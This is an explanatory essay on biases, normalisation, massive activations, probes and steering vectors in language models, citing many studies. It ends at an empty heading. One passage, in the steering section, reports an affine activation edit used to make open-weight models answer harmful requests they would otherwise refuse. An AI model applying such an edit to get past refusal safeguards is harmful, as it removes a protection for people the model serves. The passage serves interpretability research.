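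Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, confirmed this in the same model. The vectors of tokens with massive activations point in different directions before the block that creates those activations, and in almost the same direction after it. Sun and colleagues call the result "implicit parameters". They also tried nearly every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations in that position.

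The fixed size of updates helps keep this constant in place. An update of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 2,970 turns it by only 0.2 degrees, so the middle layers hardly affect its direction. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

The constant reaches other tokens through attention. An attention head's weights over the available tokens add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero even when no token is useful to the head. Heads often put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues isolated the part of an attention block's output in Llama 2 7B that came from tokens with massive activations. This part was nearly identical for every token in the text, so it works as an additive bias.

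They then trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head had an additional learned key and value, which acts as an explicit bias for attention. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch and found other ways to reduce them. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. An extra RMSNorm on each block's output reduced these to 520 and 9.8. Giving each head a gate that depends on the current token reduced the largest activation to 186 and left the perplexity at 10.1. A trained model can therefore rely completely on massive activations that a different design would not have needed.

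Their use as biases doesn't explain why these coordinates are so large, because once two coordinates dominate a vector, making them ten times larger barely changes its normalised version. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they serve a different function during training. A token that many later tokens attend to also accumulates their gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. Passing back through a normalisation layer divides a gradient by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a large vector protects the token from very large gradients.

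McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this in a small model by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient rose as the root mean square fell, so their product stayed nearly constant. The gradient depended on the size of the whole vector rather than on any one coordinate.

They also found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, limits the growth. The peak size of the massive activations was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient. Turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 in the experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains how the trained model uses these activations and the other how training determines their size.

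### Activation functions with their own scale

Most language models no longer use ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Llama models use SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies z by the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are close to ReLU when z is far from zero and close to z/2 when z is near zero. They change from one to the other when |z| is around 1, so they have a fixed scale even without a bias. A smooth function also has no sharp boundary between on and off, so regions describe such a network only approximately.

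Llama's SiLU is part of a gated layer called SwiGLU, SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) recommends a version without the SiLU, (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), called a bilinear layer. Without biases, a bilinear layer is exactly homogeneous of degree 2, because doubling x doubles both factors and quadruples their product.

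The table shows how much each function's output grows when its input doubles. In the last two rows, both factors receive the same number as input.

| Function | From 0.01 to 0.02 | From 1 to 2 | From 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GELU | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| SiLU | 2.01 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| SwiGLU | 4.02 | 4.82 | 4.00 |
| Bilinear | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Cai and colleagues classify GELU and SiLU as nearly homogeneous of degree 1. SiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.28, which is negligible for large inputs but not for the moderate inputs that a normalised layer often produces.

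The scale built into SwiGLU seems to contribute little to performance. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small language models with bilinear layers and with SwiGLU. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, it was 1.337 and 1.336. The researchers also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, while gradually changing its SiLU into a linear function, which raised the loss by only about 0.05.

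Biases do more in a bilinear layer than in an ordinary one. With biases b and c, the layer computes

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c

so they add a linear term as well as a constant. Pearce and colleagues found that training often fails to make use of this, and leaving the biases out of most of their experiments did no harm. The exception was a task in which a classifier had to compare an image's similarity to a target with a fixed threshold, which requires a constant.

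None of these activation functions makes a normalised block sensitive to the length of x, because normalisation has already removed it. They do affect how the block responds to the cosine between x and a feature's direction. If that cosine doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a bias-free ReLU neuron aligned with the direction doubles its output, while a bilinear neuron with both factors aligned quadruples it.

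This quadratic response produces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for tokens with these activations, the SiLU in one early block passes its input through almost unchanged, so the block is nearly bilinear. Its output in the affected coordinates is roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the normalised vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a large constant. Since h has length √4,096, the output is about 4,096λ when h is exactly aligned with s, but averages about λ when h points in a random direction. The first token's vector is closely aligned with s, and very few others are.

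### A linear map for a single input

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = J(x)x, where J(x) is its Jacobian. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) obtains a similar equation for language models whose layers have no biases, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The models' ordinary Jacobians don't satisfy the equation, because normalisation, attention and gated activations are nonlinear.

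Golden's method is to run the model on a text and then freeze part of each nonlinear operation at the value it had:

- In RMSNorm, the number that divides the vector becomes a constant.
- In attention, the weights on the different tokens become constants.
- In SwiGLU, the output of the SiLU becomes a constant.

The remaining operations are linear, so the frozen model is a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output vector. The relative error in this reconstruction was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, which is consistent with rounding.

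The same trick applies to f(x) = x². Freezing one of the two factors at x = 3 turns the function into 3x, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The ordinary derivative at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18 rather than 9.

The near-perfect match therefore doesn't show that language models are homogeneous, or that they are linear anywhere around the input, because any function can be written as a matrix times its input if the matrix may change with every input. Golden states that the match holds only at the input for which the matrices were computed. A bias-free ReLU network's matrix is correct throughout a cone of inputs, but the frozen matrices fail even for multiples of the input. If every embedding doubled, the frozen matrices would double the output, but the model's final RMSNorm would keep its output vector at a fixed length before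 the gains are applied.

The method gives some information about individual predictions, because it accounts for the entire output without a leftover constant. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of the effect of each matrix, and some of them corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "most". But the matrices are different for every text, so these directions may differ between texts.

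### Language models without normalisation

If normalisation were essential to how trained models work, the cones it creates might be essential too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. LayerNorm divides each vector by its standard deviation. They replaced that standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the operation affine. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement.

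The largest version, GPT-2 XL, had a loss only 0.03 higher than the original's on a filtered set of texts, or about 3% higher perplexity. The loss increased by 0.08 to 0.10 for the three smaller versions. On the unfiltered texts, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09.

The ICLR 2026 version of this paper has the more cautious title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller increase in loss, 0.0087, from removing all 25 normalisations from a model about the size of GPT-2 small that uses LeakyReLU and a different attention function.

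In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) phased out normalisation while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters. Removing it from inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The final normalisation, just before the output scores, was harder to remove. That layer is scale-invariant, so by Euler's theorem with degree 0, lengthening the last vector can't change the loss. Without the layer, the model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by lengthening the vector, and the scores grew rapidly during training. Adding a penalty on the vector's length prevented this.

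Removing LayerNorm by fixing its divisor turns a GPT-2 neuron's boundary from a circular cone back into a flat hyperplane that misses the origin, so a vector's length matters as well as its direction. The models' predictions can still stay almost the same because both boundaries cut the sphere of standard-length vectors in the same place. Baroni and colleagues also added a training penalty that pushed all tokens' vectors towards the same standard deviation, which keeps them close to that sphere. The two boundaries differ mainly for vectors of unusual length, which are rare in ordinary text.

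## How large biases are in trained models

Some biases in trained language models have large effects and others have none. Deleting one bias vector from GPT-2 small more than triples its perplexity. Replacing every key bias in RoBERTa, another 2019 language model, with random numbers changes its output only by rounding errors. Researchers have mostly measured models released between 2018 and 2023, and several newer model families have no bias parameters.

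### What counts as a large bias

The value of a bias means little without the size of the weights, so one can instead compare the boundary's distance from the origin, |b|/‖w‖, with the typical length of the neuron's inputs. The neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 has its boundary at a distance of 2. If its inputs are about 3 units long, halving an input always leaves the neuron off. If they are about 300 units long, halving one almost never changes whether the neuron is on.

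In many dimensions, this comparison understates the effect of biases because most inputs are nearly perpendicular to the weights. For the earlier GPT-2 small neuron with a bias of −2, the boundary's distance from the origin is only 7% of the inputs' length. Yet the bias keeps the neuron off for about 98% of random directions, because its magnitude is twice the standard deviation of w · x. Comparing b with the standard deviation of w · x over real inputs better indicates how often the bias changes a neuron's state.

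The constant part of a neuron's pre-activation is b plus the average of w · x, so it can be large even in a model with no bias parameters. Suppose w · x has a standard deviation of 1. If its average is −3, the neuron is almost always off without any bias. If its average is 3, a bias of −3 only centres the pre-activation on zero.

Another test is to delete or alter a bias in a trained model and measure how much worse its output gets. This doesn't show whether a model trained without it would do worse, because the trained model's other parameters have adapted to the bias. AlexNet's biases are large enough to change many of its predictions on low-contrast images, but retraining it without them lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

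Larger biases don't by themselves make a function more complicated. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave small networks random weights and biases and evaluated them on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting functions in several ways, including how much a compression algorithm could shorten the list of outputs. The size of the biases had no effect on complexity. Complicated functions require weights and biases that fit together precisely, which random sampling seldom produces.

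### Why training might make biases negative

In the toy model of superposition, a negative bias removed the false readings that features cause on their neighbours. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version for features that are either present or absent, with only one present at a time. The features' vectors are equally spaced around a circle in the plane, and each feature is read out by one ReLU neuron whose weights are that feature's vector.

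When a feature has strength s, a neuron whose weights lie at an angle θ from that feature's vector outputs

max(0, a cos θ · s + b)

where a is the squared length of the vectors. At strength 1, the feature's own neuron should output 1, so a + b = 1. With five features, the neighbours are 72 degrees away. Their neurons should output exactly 0, so a cos 72° + b = 0. Since cos 72° is 0.309, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691a = 1. Therefore a = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The remaining two neurons, at 144 degrees, have negative pre-activations and are off.

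The solution works at strength 1 but not at other strengths:

| Strength of the feature | Output of its own neuron | Output of each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.45 |

A feature of strength 0.3 gives an output of zero, because 1.447 × 0.3 is just below 0.447. Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the output by 3.6. At strength 2, the false readings return.

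The bias that removes interference therefore breaks scaling only in the readout. When the feature's strength doubles, its vector in the plane still doubles, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. But the feature no longer scales in the outputs of the five neurons, which are the next layer's activations.

Packing in more features makes the problem worse. With ten features, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, which requires a = 5.24 and b = −4.24, and any feature below 81% of full strength is read as zero. With 100 features, the bias is about −506 and the cutoff is 99.8%. A layer that reads out many crowded features this way should have long weight vectors and large negative biases, and it can handle only features that are either on or off.

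The bias also fails when several features are present together. When both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature's neuron outputs 1.447 × (0.309 + 0.309) − 0.447 = 0.447. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues call this simultaneous interference. If features occur independently with probability p, any two occur together with probability p², so the problem is small for rare features. It never arises for two-word phrases, since a token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors".

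Transformers normalise the whole vector, so whether a feature is too weak to detect depends on the other features present. After normalisation, the vector for a lone feature of strength 0.3 has the same length as at full strength, so the neuron still detects it. A weak feature alongside strong ones stays weak relative to them, and the bias can still remove it.

Biases can take either sign for reasons other than superposition. The neuron max(0, x + y − 1), which computes a logical AND, needs a negative bias even if every feature has its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues point out that a bias can also supply the average value of a feature that the model doesn't represent. Their artificial features are zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so the best such bias is the average, (1 − S)/2, which is +0.5 for a feature that is always present. Negative biases are therefore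 consistent with superposition but don't establish it.

### What keeps biases small

Biases usually start at zero. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, note that this is the default in the software libraries TensorFlow and Keras. They studied how far gradient descent then moves the biases in networks with one input and one hidden layer.

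In such a network, each hidden neuron contributes v max(0, wx + b) to the output. While the neuron is on, the gradient of the output is v with respect to b, and the neuron's activation with respect to v. Common initialisation methods scale v in proportion to 1/√m for a network with m hidden neurons, so the biases get smaller gradients than the output weights. The output weights adjust first, but while the biases are near zero, adjusting the output weights can do little more than change the function's slope on each side of the origin. If no straight line could reduce the error that remains, the biases may hardly move.

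Their main example trains a network of 16 neurons on 300 data points, none within 0.5 of the origin. Each neuron puts a kink in the function at x = −b/w, where the neuron turns on or off. All the kinks started at zero and none moved farther than 0.2, so none passed a data point. The trained network fitted one straight line to the points on the left and another to those on the right, although fitting the data well required several kinks on each side.

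Holzmüller and Steinwart proved that this happens with high probability in wide networks for a large family of datasets. In the most favourable case, the bound on how far any bias moves shrinks with the width m as m^(−3/2), ignoring a small correction to the exponent, so quadrupling the width makes the bound eight times smaller. The proof requires small training steps and no data near the origin. It also requires the best-fitting straight line for each half of the data to pass through the origin, or very close to it.

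One dataset that meets these conditions consists of (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1), together with (−1, −1), (−2, 2) and (−3, −1). The best straight line for each half is the horizontal axis. A network with six hidden neurons can fit all six points exactly, but with high probability gradient descent does no better than predicting zero everywhere. So biases can stay tiny even when fitting the data requires large ones. These conditions are too special for the result to predict the size of biases in language models, where some biases do grow large.

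Tiny changes to biases can have a large combined effect. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) fixed the weights of one-hidden-layer networks at random values and trained only the biases. As long as no neuron turns on or off, the output is a linear function of the biases, so training amounts to linear least squares with the activation patterns as inputs. They showed that the share of neurons that switch during training approaches zero as the network widens, so a wide network can learn by adjusting only its biases while its activation patterns on the training data hardly change.

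Weight decay can restrain biases as well, if it applies to them. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, calculated the effect for one input and one hidden layer. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing v by it leaves v max(0, wx + b) unchanged, so many parameter settings give the same function. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, the cheapest setting costs

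|v|√(w² + b²) = |vw|√(1 + τ²)

where τ = −b/w is the position of the kink and |vw| is the change in slope there. A kink at τ = 3 costs √10, or about 3.2, times as much as an equally sharp kink at the origin. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the cost is just |vw|, and the position of the kink doesn't matter.

Penalising the biases also leads to simpler functions. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the function that fits n data points with the smallest penalty is then unique and has at most n − 1 kinks. If the biases aren't penalised, functions with infinitely many kinks can tie for the smallest penalty. They also trained 200-neuron networks on a small dataset, with and without the bias penalty. With it, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without it, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function had a clear extra kink at zero.

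They say standard weight decay leaves out the biases, but they expect this to matter less in practice than in theory. Gradient methods update biases and weights by the same rule, which may keep both small without an explicit penalty. In their experiments, networks with very small initial parameters learned functions with few kinks whether or not the biases were penalized.

### Biases and linear learning

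*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) found that biases can make ReLU networks more linear early in training, even though they allow the networks' boundaries to lie anywhere. ReLU networks with biases learned in much the same way as linear networks with biases. On nonlinear problems this similarity was temporary, but while it lasted the networks' internal representations also resembled those of linear networks. Biases had a similar effect on image classifiers, and they strengthened networks' tendency to favour features associated with simple tasks.

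A positive bias could have this effect by keeping a neuron on for nearly every input, since a ReLU that is always on is affine. Biases also change how linear networks learn. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) showed that linear networks with biases first move towards the best constant output during training, which ignores the input. For a classifier, this output is the frequency of each class.

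Zhang and colleagues found that networks without biases can also learn the way linear networks do, but their result requires one hidden layer and symmetric data. The two findings are compatible because removing biases restricts what a shallow network can ever compute, while including them affects what it learns first. Neither is direct evidence about the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't require features to be linear functions of the input.

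### Neurons in MLP blocks

The clearest evidence of large negative biases in language models comes from early MLP blocks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. They multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. The early layers differed sharply from later ones, with long weight vectors and large negative biases, as the researchers' calculation with crowded features predicts. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

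The product suits this prediction but not measuring how much a bias matters. A neuron with weights of length 1 and a bias of −2 has the same product as one with weights of length 2 and a bias of −1, but the first neuron's boundary is 2 units from the origin and the second's is 0.5. The neurons' behaviour supports the conclusion about superposition more directly. In the early layers, neurons that responded to "social security" but not to either word paired with a different one also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

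Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found large negative biases in neurons that recur across models. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting values, and matched neurons by the correlation of their activations over 100 million tokens. In one of the models, they called 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) universal because their correlations with their matches were well above a random baseline.

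Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons typically had long weight vectors and large negative biases. Their pre-activations were strongly negative on average, so they were seldom on, but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects a single rare feature. The pre-activations of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

These results are percentiles within a layer, so they show that a universal neuron's bias is more negative than its neighbours' biases, but not how large it is relative to the standard deviation of w · x. Nobody seems to have published that ratio for the neurons of GPT-2 or Pythia, although anyone could calculate it from the public weights and a sample of text. The calculation should include the LayerNorm offset.

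*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) gives some idea of how strong the constants can be in the OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never turned on across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some may detect patterns too rare to occur in the sample. Biases could be keeping the others off, but so could LayerNorm offsets or a large component that all the inputs share.

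### Attention biases

An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can attend to. Each of the three is a matrix times an activation vector, plus a bias in models that have one. Each token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

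Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, show that the three biases have very different effects:

- The key bias adds the same amount to every token's score, namely its dot product with the query. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the key bias has no effect.
- The query bias adds a different amount to each token's score, depending on the token's key. It makes some tokens attract more attention whatever the query is.
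- The value bias appears in full in the head's output, because the weights add up to 1. It is a constant vector that the head adds for every token.

To test this, they replaced the biases in classifiers based on RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5, one type of bias at a time. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
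|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Training GPT-2 small from scratch without key biases also made no difference, with an average loss of 2.9250 compared with 2.9251.

Random numbers of this size may be far from the trained values, so the table shows only how sensitive the model is to disturbance. Setting the biases to zero is a better test of how much the model relies on them. Namazifar and colleagues did this in the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BART, and recorded the largest change in any entry of the final activations over 100 sentences. With the query biases at zero, the largest change was between 1 and 10 in three of the four models and between 0.1 and 1 in RoBERTa-large. With the value biases at zero,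 it was between 1 and 10 only in RoBERTa-base.

They argue that value biases matter more than query biases. The accuracy figures support this, but in both versions of BART, removing the query biases changed the activations more. They don't report how setting biases to zero affects accuracy.

Their proof also assumes that the key enters the dot product unchanged. Many newer models, including Pythia, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. If the model adds the key bias before this rotation, the bias contributes a different amount at each position, so it no longer cancels.

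Biases can also help adapt a model, whatever their original size. The BitFit method fine-tunes only the biases and leaves the weights unchanged. Namazifar and colleagues used BitFit with a new classification layer to adapt RoBERTa-large to the sentiment task, and the model reached 95.8% accuracy. Leaving the key biases out of the fine-tuning made no significant difference.

### Word frequency and the output layer

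Language models also seem to begin by learning a constant solution. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that after about 1,000 training updates, a model predicts each word roughly in proportion to its overall frequency, whatever the context. Meister and colleagues observed the same stage in translation models.

A bias in the output layer would be an obvious place to store these frequencies. The output layer gives every word a score, and adding b to a word's score multiplies its probability by eᵇ before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If b is the logarithm of the word's frequency, the multiplier is the frequency.

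In their translation models, however, this bias hardly moved from its initial value, even when it started at zero, so the models must have stored word frequencies elsewhere. Starting the bias at the logarithm of each word's frequency gave comparable or better translations on five of six datasets and usually sped up learning. The bias then starts at −4.6 for a word that makes up 1% of the text, and at −13.8 for a word that occurs once in a million. The size of these biases therefore depends mostly on how the developers initialised them, and is weak evidence of what the task requires.

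GPT-2 has no bias in its output layer, but the offset β of its final LayerNorm can act as one. It adds β · e to the score of a word with output vector e, regardless of context.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, deleted this offset from all four sizes of GPT-2. They measured how far each model's average predictions were from the word frequencies in its training data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They also measured perplexity.

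| Model | KL divergence with the offset | KL divergence without it | Perplexity with the offset | Perplexity without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

A bias that is important in a small model can be nearly dispensable in a larger model of the same design. The smallest model depends heavily on the offset, while GPT-2 XL's perplexity rises by only 6% without it. The larger models predict word frequencies equally well, so they must store most of the word-frequency information in other parameters.

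BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, has an output layer with a separate bias for every word, and a final LayerNorm offset. Deleting the output bias from BERT base raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23, while deleting the offset, which has far fewer entries (768), raised it to 0.39.

The offset works because word frequency corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of output vectors. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of the offset and a word's output vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

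The model adds the same offset vector for every token, so this direction isn't a feature of the input in the usual sense. In BERT base, the vectors before the addition were nearly perpendicular to the offset, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the vectors overlapped with the offset more than they would by chance.

### Which language models have biases

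Several prominent model families released since 2024 have no bias parameters. The last three rows of the table rely on Golden's work on locally linear maps, which used versions of these models because their layers have no biases.

| Model | Year | Attention and MLP biases | Normalisation offset | Output-layer bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
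| Pythia | 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | No | No | No |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | No | No | No |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | No | No | No |

Three families are too few to establish that current models in general lack biases. Models from the same developer can also differ, so the table doesn't show whether later versions have them.

By 2023, some developers had removed biases from both the linear layers and LayerNorm. Namazifar and colleagues report that they did so after observing that training became more stable. This doesn't imply that the biases in existing models were small or useless.

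Saving memory is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving out biases. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² attention and MLP weights and about 11d biases and LayerNorm offsets. The biases and offsets make up about 0.12% of the layer's parameters at GPT-2 small's width of 768, and about 0.02% at a width of 4,096.

In models without biases, the comparable quantity is the average of each neuron's weighted input, relative to its standard deviation. No one seems to have published this measurement across the neurons of any model from 2025 or 2026. The constants in such models can be important, as the massive activations in Llama 2 7B show.

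## Origins and intercepts in probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Activation vectors don't centre on zero, so the point from which a direction is measured matters. Probes, steering methods and sparse autoencoders all set this point, usually through a bias. They also return directions for almost any data, so finding one is weak evidence that the model represents the feature as a direction.

### Two clusters and two origins

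Suppose activation vectors cluster around (10, 4) for texts that lack some property and around (10, 6) for texts that have it. The directions to these two centres are only 9 degrees apart when measured from zero, but they are opposite, (0, −1) and (0, 1), when measured from the centres' mean, (10, 5).

Activations in trained models often share a large component, like the first coordinate here. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed that this component can hide the differences between topics. They averaged the activations in one layer of GPT-2 XL separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. For each average, they listed the five tokens whose output vectors had the largest dot products with it. All three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they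 subtracted the mean activation over a sample of training text from each average, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious".

Differences between vectors don't depend on the origin. Subtracting the same vector from both (10, 6) and (10, 4) leaves their difference at (0, 2). A method therefore needs centring if it uses the mean of a single class, but not if it uses the difference between two class means.

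### Linear and affine features

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that most work on the linear representation hypothesis doesn't say whether "linear" allows a constant term. If r is the feature's vector, the strength of a linear feature in an activation vector v is

α = r · v / ‖r‖²

An affine feature has a reference point v₀ as well, and its strength is

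α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

In the example, r is (0, 2). The linear formula gives a strength of 2 for texts without the property and 3 for texts with it. With v₀ = (10, 4), the affine formula gives 0 and 1. Only the component of v₀ along r affects the result, so using (0, 4) as the reference point would give the same strengths.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose see no reason to treat the zero vector as the point where a behaviour is absent. Typical activations can be far from zero, and most behaviours are typically present to some degree.

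Doubling an activation vector doubles the strength of a linear feature, but not necessarily that of an affine feature. For example, doubling (10, 4) to (20, 8) raises the affine strength from 0 to 2, so rescaling can make an absent affine feature appear. Only the displacement from v₀ scales with an affine feature's strength, as in Olah's example of a shifted zero point.

An offset can also preserve information about a feature's strength when activations are normalised. If the only active feature has the vector (0, 1) and starts from zero, strengths 1 and 2 become identical after rescaling to length 1. If it starts from (10, 0), the two strengths give (10, 1) and (10, 2). After rescaling, their second coordinates are 0.0995 and 0.196, so the value for strength 2 is still almost twice the value for strength 1.

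### Intercepts in probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes w · h + b for an activation vector h and predicts that a property is present when the result is positive. Like a neuron's bias, the intercept b moves the decision boundary away from the origin. In the example, a probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −5 has its boundary halfway between the clusters, at a height of 5.

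A probe without an intercept can also separate the two centres, with weights (−0.5, 1), but its weight vector is 27 degrees away from the direction between the clusters, and it fails when the first coordinate varies. For example, it misclassifies (5, 4) and (15, 6), which the probe with an intercept classifies correctly.

The weight of −0.5 on the first coordinate contributes about −5 to every result, so it acts as the missing intercept. This is the lifting trick again, and any nearly constant component of a model's activations makes it possible. A probe that succeeds without an intercept therefore doesn't show that the feature starts from the zero vector.

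A probe can need an intercept even when the feature is linear, so needing one doesn't show that the feature is affine. Suppose a linear feature has the vector (1, 1), and a researcher wants to separate its weak cases, at (2, 2), from its strong cases, at (4, 4). Both points lie on the same ray from zero, so no probe without an intercept can separate them, even though the feature's strength is its length along that ray.

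### Steering from a reference point

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In contrastive activation addition, a common method, researchers take the mean activation for examples with a behaviour, subtract the mean for examples without it, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes this as adding a learned bias.

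Another method, directional ablation, removes the component of each activation along the difference vector r. It sets the linear strength to zero, which need not be where the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues combine the two methods and correct the origin:

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

Here proj takes the component along r, v₀ is the mean for examples without the behaviour, and α is the desired strength. The table shows each method applied to the two clusters.

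| Operation | Starting from (10, 4) | Starting from (10, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Add r | (10, 6) | (10, 8) |
| Remove the component along r | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Remove it, then add r | (10, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Affine edit with α = 0 | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
| Affine edit with α = 1 | (10, 6) | (10, 6) |

Addition overshoots when the behaviour is already present, and ablation moves both clusters to a point where the model has no typical activations. Only the affine edit always moves activations into the intended cluster.

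Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open-weight models, using it to make them refuse or answer both harmful and harmless requests. The edit controlled refusal more consistently than addition did. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, ablation produced strings of meaningless characters, while the affine edit produced coherent text.

Their title is stronger than this evidence supports. Ablation works well in several other models, so zero may be an acceptable reference point for refusal in those. Control was also imperfect in Llama 3 8B, where the edit worked best with α at −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether refusal has a nonlinear part.

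Centring matters more when there is no opposite class to subtract. Jorgensen and colleagues extracted vectors from the language model GPT-J, each averaged over examples of one simple task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding a vector should make the model perform its task without instructions. At the layer where centring worked best, subtracting the mean raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English–French translation. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the strength of the activations' shared offset didn't predict where it would help. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that older methods that subtract an opposite prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love", may work partly because the subtraction cancels the mean.

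### Erasing a concept

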